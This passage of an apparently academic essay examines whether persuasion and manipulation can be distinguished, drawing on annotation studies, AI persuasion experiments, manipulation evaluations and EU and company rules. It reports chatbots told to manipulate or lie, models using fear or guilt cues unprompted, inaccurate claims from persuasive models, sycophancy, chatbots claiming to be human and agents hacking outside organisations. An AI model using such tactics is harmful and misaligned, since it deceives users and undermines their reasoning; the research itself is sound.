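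- *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) looks for five "dark patterns", or undesirable ways of steering users, in a chatbot's help with creative work. Its three authors labelled 24 of the chatbot's outputs.

The table shows their results and those from the Polish dataset. In the weighted figures, a small difference between ratings counts as less disagreement than a large one.

| Source | What annotators judged | Agreement |
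|---|---|---|
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | Manipulation of information | kappa 0.78 |
| *CLAIM* | Whether a dialogue is manipulative | kappa 0.68 |
| *CLAIM* | Which of 11 techniques it contains | alpha 0.41 |
| *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* | Five dark patterns, on average | Fleiss' kappa 0.39 |
| Szczęsny and colleagues | How clearly influence is present | weighted kappa 0.41 |
| Szczęsny and colleagues | How severe the consequences might be | weighted kappa 0.14 |
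| Szczęsny and colleagues | Whether the target gave in | kappa 0.91 |

Annotators of the courtroom dialogues agreed much more on whether someone was manipulating than on how they were doing it. This is a problem for any rule that bans a list of techniques, but less of a problem for the claim that people can recognise manipulation.

The Polish annotators agreed far more about what happened than about how bad it was. The figure of 0.91 overstates their agreement about what happened, because it leaves out about 45% of the answers, in which they said it was hard to tell whether the target had given in. Even so, 0.14 is very low agreement about how bad it was. If calling an influence manipulative requires judging how much harm it does, as some moralized definitions would imply, people will probably also disagree about which influences are manipulative.

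### Reading the agreement figures

High agreement may show only that annotators learned the same rules. The three authors who looked for dark patterns settled their criteria together before labelling anything. Two AI models, Claude and GPT, agreed with each other about the conversations in *What People Choose Not to Say* even more than the two students did, with a kappa of 0.85. That could be because both models identify manipulation accurately, but they may also have learned from similar text and make the same mistakes. Different training can also make groups disagree, as it may have done with the psychologists and political scientists whom Altay and colleagues surveyed.

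*CLAIM* also aimed to keep only dialogues on which most of its researchers agreed. This makes sense for training software on clear examples, but it removes many of the borderline cases that matter to the argument from vagueness. The agreement figure may therefore be higher than it would be for ordinary courtroom dialogue.

Consistent labels show that people can apply the rule in the same way, which a principled line requires, but not that the rule identifies manipulation. Football referees could learn to penalise every player in red boots and agree almost perfectly, even though wearing red boots isn't a foul.

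Low agreement scores are just as easy to misread. All three annotators found sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in nearly all of the chatbot's outputs, yet kappa for sycophancy was only 0.11. This is because kappa corrects for chance agreement. If two people each say "yes" 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of cases by chance, so even 85% actual agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.17. The annotators mostly agreed that the chatbot was sycophantic, but too few outputs were clearly not sycophantic to show whether they could distinguish the two.

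Annotators sometimes judge different things. The teenager and the communication expert who read about Kuba's jeans listed five techniques between them but agreed on only two. In a comment, the expert attributed one of the other three to Kuba, who tells his mother that everyone wears ripped jeans. So they disagreed at least partly about whose influence they were supposed to label.

Annotators may also set the threshold in different places. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 14 trained annotators score chatbot dialogues for 15 manipulative strategies, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, and scoring habits differed even among people who scored the same dialogues. After the researchers adjusted for this, the human scores correlated at 0.459 with those of an AI judge. The researchers take this as support for the judge's reliability, but the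 AI's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. They had told the judge to count even one extra sentence of sympathy if the chatbot had planned it as a tactic. A stricter threshold would have given the same dialogues lower scores.

Missing context is probably the most important cause. An annotator who saw only the words couldn't tell why the surgeon chose hers or what the chatbot left out. Klenk doubts that any pattern of words is enough to identify manipulation, because the same message can be manipulative in one conversation and harmless in another. The students who labelled recorded conversations had the full background evidence, and they agreed more than annotators did on any other general judgment about manipulation in these datasets. But nobody compared them with students who saw only the recordings, so the background may not be the reason.

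Labels based on wording are also poor measures of whether an influence works. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) applied four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, including the courtroom one, to 1,035 conversations between people and a chatbot. Of nine scores, only a rating of overall persuasiveness was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the relation was weak (0.137). The other labels may still be right, since an attempt at manipulation can fail. But a regulator who counts manipulative phrases won't learn how much people's opinions changed.

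### Scattered or partisan?

The prediction of scattered disagreement fits the full range of cases better. People disagree about jeans and courtroom questions, where neither party has a stake. They also agree well above chance in such cases, which would be surprising if use of the word depended only on the speaker's political standing. In all but 84 of the 1,021 texts in the Polish dataset, a majority of the five annotators settled which techniques were present, even though their individual lists often differed. Ackerman and Cohen would expect this pattern of clear cases with disputed ones at the edges.

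The partisan prediction is better supported in politics. The annotation studies are weak evidence against it, because two students or three co-authors are too few to reveal a difference between parties, and most of what they labelled wasn't political. The choice of material and rules could also be biased. *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* argues that because "misinformation" has such a negative tone, researchers have a conflict of interest when they decide what counts as misinformation, and the same is surely true of "manipulation".

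The two explanations may also work together. If a nudge is a borderline case, the meaning of "manipulative" doesn't determine whether the word applies, so people's feelings about food stamps or tax breaks can sway their judgment. On this view, partisanship should strongly affect judgments of a slanted but accurate leaflet and barely affect judgments of a forged letter, whereas on the label theory it should affect both about equally. Researchers could test this by showing both documents to voters from each party and changing only which party is named as the sender.

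## Whether the distinction applies to AI persuaders

A voter who gets a leaflet can ask what the party that printed it was trying to do, but it is less clear what she should ask about a chatbot. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) review research on persuasion by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion, which relies on open argument, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. But they think there may often be no clear line between the two, and that whether the distinction is tenable "may turn out to be an empirical question".

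### Machines without intentions

Many definitions of persuasion and manipulation require a speaker with intentions and beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether language models have either. McKenna avoids the problem by treating AI as a persuasive technology, like radio or television. Broadcasters have intentions even though radios don't, and a campaign that sets up a chatbot to argue for a driving charge can likewise intend to change voters' minds by giving them reasons. This approach doesn't cover effects nobody intended. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that training a model on people's ratings of its answers may reward it for manipulating them, even if its developers don't want that. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, the philosopher Jessica Pepp and three co-authors deal with such cases by not requiring intention.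 They identify manipulation by what an influence does to a person and why it occurs, so the manipulator doesn't need a mind.

Pepp and her co-authors have to explain why accidents don't count as manipulation. They imagine Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious and steps around it. The mud has misled and frightened her, but it hasn't manipulated her. They propose that a behaviour or feature is manipulative only if it occurs partly *because* it tends to influence people in that way. The mud's effect on pedestrians is no part of why it looks like a crack, whereas Facebook's advertising system shows a user a certain advertisement partly because people like him tend to click on it.

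This condition rules out accidents but doesn't separate manipulation from persuasion, because a good teacher also chooses an explanation partly because it tends to convince pupils. Pepp and her co-authors therefore combine their condition with an account of the influence itself, such as Anne Barnhill's. On her account, manipulation makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, usually against their interests. People still disagree about whose ideals count, in human cases as well as those involving AI.

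### What a chatbot can hide

Jones and Bergen call manipulation covert, and Smith and colleagues say it often works by obscuring the influencer's intentions. It isn't obvious how this applies to a system that selects replies for their effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model", a second AI that predicted how far a reply would move the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The chatbot didn't choose which reply to send, so it is hard to say that it was hiding a plan.

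"Covert" still has a clear meaning here if it describes what the user doesn't know, for example that the system discarded eleven other replies and picked this one to change his mind. Habermas's work suggests a practical test, which is whether the influence would survive if someone told him. For human persuaders this is usually a thought experiment, but researchers can run it on a chatbot by giving the same system to thousands of people and telling only some of them what it is doing.

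Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran a test like this with an AI that argued against conspiracy theories. The AI was still effective when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. By contrast, in Smith and colleagues' experiment, labels that exposed a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives removed most of its effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the labels revealed much more than the warning did. But it suggests that some AI systems depend on the user's ignorance and others don't, so we can look for covertness in a machine.

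### True facts and mixed conversations

Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example where there may be no bright line. A language model is trained on far more text than any campaigner has read, so it can probably find facts that support almost any position. The chatbot that argues for a driving charge does not need to lie if it can choose from hundreds of true statements and leave out those that weaken its case.

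This is a problem for any test based only on whether a chatbot's statements are true and relevant, but less so for a test based on what the chatbot left out and whether the voter would have wanted to know it. Such a test may be easier to apply to a chatbot than to a person. An investigator can't usually find out which facts a historian knew and suppressed, but she can ask the same model to argue against the charge and compare the two answers. She would still have to decide which of the missing facts mattered.

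Jones and Bergen also point out that a person or an AI told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative strategies. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, researchers told an AI adviser to build rapport with people and respond to their questions and concerns, and allowed it to lie if that made its side sound more persuasive. We may be unable to give one verdict on the whole of such a conversation, but we can still judge its parts. If a car dealer is honest about the engine and lies about the mileage, we can say which part was dishonest and ask whether the buyer would have bought the car without the lie. For a human salesman the answer is mostly guesswork, because nobody can repeat the sale without the lie, but experimenters can test a chatbot by changing one instruction and running thousands of new conversations.

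### How chatbots change minds

The experiment with the reward model was part of a much larger project. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them of an assigned position, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The 707 issues were politically balanced, so the models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions.

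Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group. Simply telling a model to be as persuasive as it could moved them by 8.3 points, and the instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than that. Giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

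The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. These correlations don't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because a model that cites more facts may also sound more like an expert.

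Costello and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly in two experiments with a total of 2,193 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and the AI argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers told it to inform rather than persuade, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the participant. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments.

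That last version still said the theory was false. An AI that contradicts people and won't say why may seem evasive, so part of the loss could come from annoyance. But the transcripts and the participants' own explanations also linked larger changes of belief to factual argument, not to rapport, storytelling or empathy.

Facts may also explain why AI can be more persuasive than humans. In an August 2025 experiment on immigration, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found four chatbots more persuasive than a human advocate in a video. The comparison favored the chatbots, since the video lasted no more than a minute and viewers couldn't ask the advocate questions.

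Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the humans a better chance. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations, the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

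The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally, it wrote 294 words per reply and began answering in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. This suggests that the AI won by supplying more information, not by finding subtler ways to influence people. Beyond shifting opinion ratings, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

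The two lines of research produced different results on how much quantity matters. The AI still argued effectively against conspiracy theories when its replies were halved, but its political arguments became less persuasive when its replies were cut to about a sixth and slowed down. The difference could come from the size of the cut or from the subject. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory for one reason may need only one good answer to that reason.

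### If the facts are partly false

These results pose a problem for the ubiquity objection. If persuasion depended mainly on warmth, storytelling or flattery, removing the facts should have made less difference. The AI's fluent style was present throughout, so the experiments don't rule out non-rational influence. But they suggest that the AI's influence depended much more on apparent reasons than on the other features the researchers varied.

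The word "apparent" is needed because the political experiments counted claims that could be checked, whether or not they were true, and many were false. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. The instruction to use facts made the models most persuasive, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that instruction, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

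The researchers also estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

On one reading of Gorgias's *Helen*, true and false speeches differ but have the same power over a listener who doesn't know the facts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) may give a sceptic support for a similar view of AI. It reports that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, and suggests that "ostensible" facts may be enough to persuade people even when the claims are untrue.

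The evidence on whether false claims persuade as well as true ones is thin, though. In the 2025 political experiments, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tested large-scale lying. Across all conditions, false claims gave no detectable extra advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that errors are a by-product of making so many claims. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI is equally good at producing true and false beliefs.

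Even if false claims persuade as well as true ones, it doesn't follow that persuasion and manipulation are the same. A forged banknote buys as much as a real one until somebody checks it, but only because people accept real ones. Similarly, a false statistic persuades people who are trying to follow the evidence. If false claims are equally persuasive, that is a good reason to worry about the listener, as Gorgias's argument already suggested, but not to deny the difference between persuasion and manipulation.

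The experiments do undermine the idea that persuasion uses argument while manipulation uses emotion. By that standard, the most persuasive chatbots would often count as the most rational, including those that make six false claims in nine minutes. It works better to ask whether an influence leads people into mistakes, because a fact-checker can count false claims without having a view on the policy being discussed.

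The number of claims alone could also be a non-rational influence. Petty and Briñol reported that inattentive readers simply count arguments, and hardly anyone could check 22 claims during a short conversation. The shorter replies in Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest that people weren't just counting arguments when they discussed conspiracy theories. In the political experiments, some participants may have been impressed mainly by how much the AI said.

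False claims also raise the question of who is at fault. Suppose a campaign sincerely asks a chatbot for accurate facts and never checks what it tells voters. Noggle's 1996 standard depends on what the influencer believes, so by that standard the campaign hasn't manipulated anyone. Klenk holds that manipulators are careless about whether their methods reveal reasons, and on that view the campaign may well have manipulated voters. The choice between theories matters more here for AI than for a human campaigner, who usually knows what she has just said.

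### Google DeepMind's test for manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), an evaluation for Google DeepMind, starts from the distinction that the sceptic rejects. It defines rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaving people free to reflect on them. It defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

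They measure two things separately. *Propensity* is how often a model's replies contain manipulative cues. *Efficacy* is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. To measure propensity, they had another language model look for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
- making someone doubt their surroundings
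- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third of them read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In about half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the rest, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants could then act on their opinions, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for a cause.

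The researchers measured cues only in the policy conversations. The model used these tactics in 30.3% of replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% even without being told to.

More than tripling the rate of cues had little effect on what people did. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. In the investment experiments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing beliefs or getting people to stake money. That version did reverse more beliefs about health supplements. Results also varied by country, and India differed most from the other two.

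People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations where it maligned others or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model might, for example, have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

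The evaluation shows that researchers can apply the distinction to an AI without first deciding whether it has intentions. But the eight cues cover only part of the definition of manipulation. They don't include leaving out important facts, and the model's arguments were one-sided by design in both versions. A chatbot that calmly told a voter only the facts in favour of a driving charge could score zero, while an accurate flood warning might count as an appeal to fear. People who label manipulative techniques also often disagree, which is a problem for any judge that looks for such cues.

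Akbulut and colleagues' measure of efficacy doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. They acknowledge this by calling it "persuasive efficacy", since a participant might have changed his mind because of a manipulative cue or a good argument in the same conversation. They also use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, so the word already implies a moral judgment. Shen and colleagues instead separate identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong, which is closer to what a principled line requires.

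### The Shanghai test for changes of opinion

Another way to test models is to measure only how much they change opinions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report. Their definition mentions unfair or hidden influence as a particular concern, but they count any significant shift in opinion as "successful persuasion and manipulation".

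In the new tests, the targets were other language models, not people. In one, a model tried to reverse another model's attitude, and any shift in the intended direction counted as a success. In the other, a model tried to influence how other models voted. The table gives the results for all ten persuaders.

| Persuading model | Average opinion shift | Success in reversing attitudes | Success in influencing votes |
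|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.97 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 3.96 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1-8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Grok-4 | 3.62 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3.37 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
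| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

The two tests rank the models differently. Doubao had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes and the highest at influencing votes. Liu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with human participants on nine controversial topics, in which more capable models were generally more persuasive. But the scores in the table don't show how persuasive these ten models would be with people. Liu and colleagues say that language models are biased towards compliance because their training rewards them for pleasing users, so the high scores may partly reflect targets that were easy to persuade.

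Measuring only the change of opinion catches respectable-looking influence that counting cues can miss, such as a chatbot changing minds by leaving out half the evidence. But it also counts honest persuasion in the same way. An AI that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory with accurate evidence can get the same score as one that talks someone into it with forged documents. A sceptic who sees no difference between them should be content with that score, but most people would want to know which of the two they were dealing with.

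Ignoring the difference between persuasion and manipulation also affects what counts as a remedy. Liu and colleagues trained two language models to resist persuasion and reduced their average opinion shift by 62% and 49%. The training rewarded the models for keeping strongly held positions, so a smaller shift could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. A model with a false belief should give it up when presented with a good argument. The researchers checked that the models could still write programs and answer science questions, but these tests don't measure whether good arguments could still change the models' positions.

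Readers who compare models on "persuasion" need to know what each developer measured. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that some evaluations measure whether a model succeeds in persuading and others whether it tries, and that developers report several kinds of evaluation under the same heading. A model could score high on one measure and low on the other. Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest this, since its use of manipulative cues was a poor guide to its effect on people.

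### What "contentious" means in the International AI Safety Report

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues note that experts often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. They call the distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

Their own summary of the evidence shows the difficulty. A table of experiments on models' "manipulation capabilities" includes the original study of AI and conspiracy theories, in which conversations reduced belief by 16.5 percentage points. They describe this in a note as an example of "arguably beneficial persuasion". But the benefit doesn't settle whether the influence was manipulative. The later experiments by Costello and colleagues are more useful on that question, because the effect persisted when participants were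 told the AI's aim, and it depended on evidence and argument.

The statement gives the sceptic less support than it may seem to. It is good evidence that experts disagree about how to classify many cases, but Bengio and colleagues still use the distinction to decide what to focus on. Another of their examples can be recognised as manipulation without settling the hard cases. In it, an AI compiles a profile of a researcher and uses it to write an email inviting her to join a project that doesn't exist. The email flatters her by mentioning a paper she really wrote, in order to get her to click on a link.

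## Rules for persuasive AI with and without the line

Ordinary fraud law covers an email that invites a researcher to join a project that doesn't exist. Governments and AI companies have also written rules for influence that falls short of fraud, and most of these rules rely on some distinction between persuasion and manipulation. A sceptic who rejects the distinction needs rules that work without it. Two versions of the chatbot that gives a voter only the true facts in favour of a driving charge are a useful test of both kinds of rule. One runs on the campaign's website under the campaign's name. The other is a general assistant whose maker has secretly taken the campaign's money to favour the charge.

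### What the European ban requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists harmful manipulation first among the nine practices the Act prohibits. The Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament pressed to extend the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques. That addition made it necessary to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

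The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from 2025, divide the ban, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions. A system breaks the law only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
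4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.

The first condition covers both the company that builds a chatbot and the campaign that uses it. The second is harder to apply, because the Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those meant to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. People may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it, so the ban isn't limited to hidden influence. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

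The Commission says that no human has to intend the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to require an intention. A system may have learned manipulative tactics from its training data or from people's ratings of its answers. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors likewise identify manipulation without asking whether there is a mind behind it. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken precautions against likely harm. It usually exempts invented facts too, if the company has warned users about them and the system isn't meant for a sensitive context such as an election.

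The third condition could cover selective facts. The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing the relevant information, including the risks and benefits of each option. It draws on consumer law, under which the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. A voter who has heard only one side of the argument about the charge arguably cannot make an informed decision.

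Neither version of the chatbot meets the fourth condition. The main harms that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a voter who changes his mind about a traffic scheme has suffered none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly observes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing them significant harm. An official could try to count the charge itself as a financial harm to drivers, but that would mean taking a side in the campaign.

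### What the Commission calls lawful persuasion

The Commission considers the distinction between manipulation and persuasion crucial to the scope of the ban. In its view, persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about the AI system's objectives and how the system works, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them evaluate that information.

That standard is demanding, since few human advocates help their listeners find flaws in the advocate's arguments. The assistant with a secret sponsor clearly fails it, and the campaign's own chatbot may fail too, because it hides its omissions. But a system that fails the standard is illegal only if it also meets the ban's other conditions. The Act therefore permits a good deal of influence that the Commission wouldn't call persuasion. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal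 techniques to help people quit smoking, which is legal because the discomfort of quitting isn't a significant harm.

To this extent, the Commission separates how a system influences people from whether the influence is harmful, as a principled line requires. It is less careful elsewhere, where it says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both parties. On that description, people who approve of a health campaign will be quicker to call its methods persuasion than people who think it does harm.

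The Commission adds that a practice is more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with other laws, such as those on data protection. This is slightly circular, but it gives a company something definite to check, for example whether users consented to the use of their data. The guidelines aren't binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

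### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's AI Office oversees an assistant if the same company makes both the assistant and its underlying model. National authorities oversee most other systems, which would include a campaign's chatbot that runs on another company's model. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and authorities can also have a system withdrawn, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

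When the Commission reviewed its list of prohibited practices before enforcement began, it had no reported breaches to learn from, according to a Portuguese summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. This first enforcement test is unlikely to settle what "purposefully manipulative" means, because it concerns hacking.

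The EU may also list specific tricks. A leaked draft would blacklist ten manipulative designs for online services, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). A company can check its website against a list more easily than against a definition, but a list covers only tricks that somebody has already thought of.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

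Cass Sunstein, who is content with an approximate definition of manipulation, also thinks the law can begin with particular practices. In *Manipulation* (Sunstein 2025), he offers two quite different definitions and accepts that there are others.

Sunstein worries that a general legal right not to be manipulated would be too vague and too broad. He would start by prohibiting practices that take people's money without their real consent, which he compares to theft. One of his examples is a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and adds $90 in compulsory fees. A court could rule against the hotel without deciding whether a guilt trip is manipulative. Philosophers who think "manipulation" has clear cases but a blurred boundary can therefore accept this part of his proposal.

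Another of his examples closely resembles the chatbot. A property company presents its information so that tenants think only about the monthly rent and overlook very high costs for electricity, water and repairs. Everything it tells them could be true. He also describes people who deceive without lying, such as a seller who stresses that a house has needed no repairs for ten years when it will clearly need many within six months.

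The chatbot does to the voter roughly what the property company does to its tenants, but it gets his support rather than money. Sunstein includes people's votes among the things that liars and deceivers try to take without consent, so his moral complaint seems to cover the chatbot, but a legal right that starts with money does not.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies can hold their own models to stricter rules than the law does. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document, called a constitution, about how its Claude models should act. Anthropic wants the models to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion. They may not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions through selective emphasis or statements that are only technically true. If a model would be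 uncomfortable telling a user how it is influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign. This is close to the test that Habermas's work suggests.

The assistant with the secret sponsor would break these rules. It is less clear whether the campaign's own chatbot would, because Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to what a model sincerely asserts. A persuasive essay that someone has asked for doesn't count as a lie, and a chatbot that openly argues for a campaign may be similar.

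OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, prohibits models from steering users towards the models' own agendas, and counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. The 2025 versions allowed general persuasive content about politics, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, were blunter and prohibited customers from using its models for any political campaigning or lobbying. This rule can be applied without telling persuasion from manipulation, and it would stop the campaign from using OpenAI's models for its chatbot. But it would also stop a campaign whose chatbot gave voters the best arguments on both sides.

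An obvious weakness of all these rules is that the company enforces them and can change them. If the maker of a general assistant has secretly taken a campaign's money, it is unlikely to report itself.

### False statements and hidden sponsors

Many laws already work without the line. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also prohibited systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, as the European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. An official can apply this ban by checking what a system produces, without asking how it influences anyone. A sceptic could propose a similar ban on false statements of fact by persuasive AI.

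A ban on false claims would affect some very persuasive systems, since the most persuasive AIs in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also made many false claims. But the driving-charge chatbot says nothing false, so the ban would not cover it. The ban would also give officials the power to decide what is true, which is dangerous in politics. American courts would probably reject a general ban. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal, even though the defendant's claim was a lie.

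A disclosure rule interferes less with what people may say. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers have to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Businesses have had to comply with the new transparency rules since August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU's rules on political advertising also require political advertisements to be labelled as such, with some information about any use of AI to target them.

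Disclosure needs more than a label to work. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes chatbots on Character.ai that claimed to be human when asked in November 2026. One was playing Oscar Wilde, so its users presumably knew it wasn't human, but the answers show why a disclosure rule should also cover what a chatbot says about itself in conversation.

People may also know that an AI is trying to persuade them and still change their minds, as Costello and colleagues' participants did. The think tank interface concludes in its *Position Statement* that disclosure is a useful first step but doesn't protect people enough by itself.

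For the driving-charge chatbot, the sponsor's name matters much more than the fact that it is an AI. A voter who knows that the campaign is paying will expect a one-sided case and can look for the other side. The disclosure rule would therefore expose the secretly sponsored assistant but change nothing for the campaign's own chatbot, which already carries the campaign's name. The rule might also need to make the campaign reveal that it told the chatbot to leave facts out.

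Disclosure can also harm honest speakers who have good reasons to hide their names. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets in a case about Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out leaflets opposing a school tax. A rule for AI could reduce this harm by applying only to organisations that spend above a certain amount.

### Liability and loyalty

A sceptic might prefer to ignore methods and make companies pay for the harm their systems cause. The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, partly takes this approach for children. It would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would apply to AI companions that minors can use and to some general chatbots. It wouldn't require anyone to decide whether a friendly remark is manipulative. But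 Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that it is hard to say where engagement ends and dependency begins, or to test for a harm that may take a long time to appear.

Liability is harder to defend when honest advice turns out badly. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a patient all the relevant facts, he chooses an operation with a 10% death rate, and he dies. If the company has to pay regardless of how the chatbot advised him, it has a reason to stop giving advice about risky operations. Courts usually prevent this by asking whether the adviser was at fault. But then they have to examine how the adviser gave the advice, which the sceptic wanted to avoid.

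In politics, it is hard to say what the harm is. Supporters of the driving charge think that the voter and his city are better off if he votes for it, and opponents think the opposite. A court that awarded damages for persuading him would have to take a side. Liability works well enough for broken bones and lost savings, but in political cases it is less even-handed than a rule about methods.

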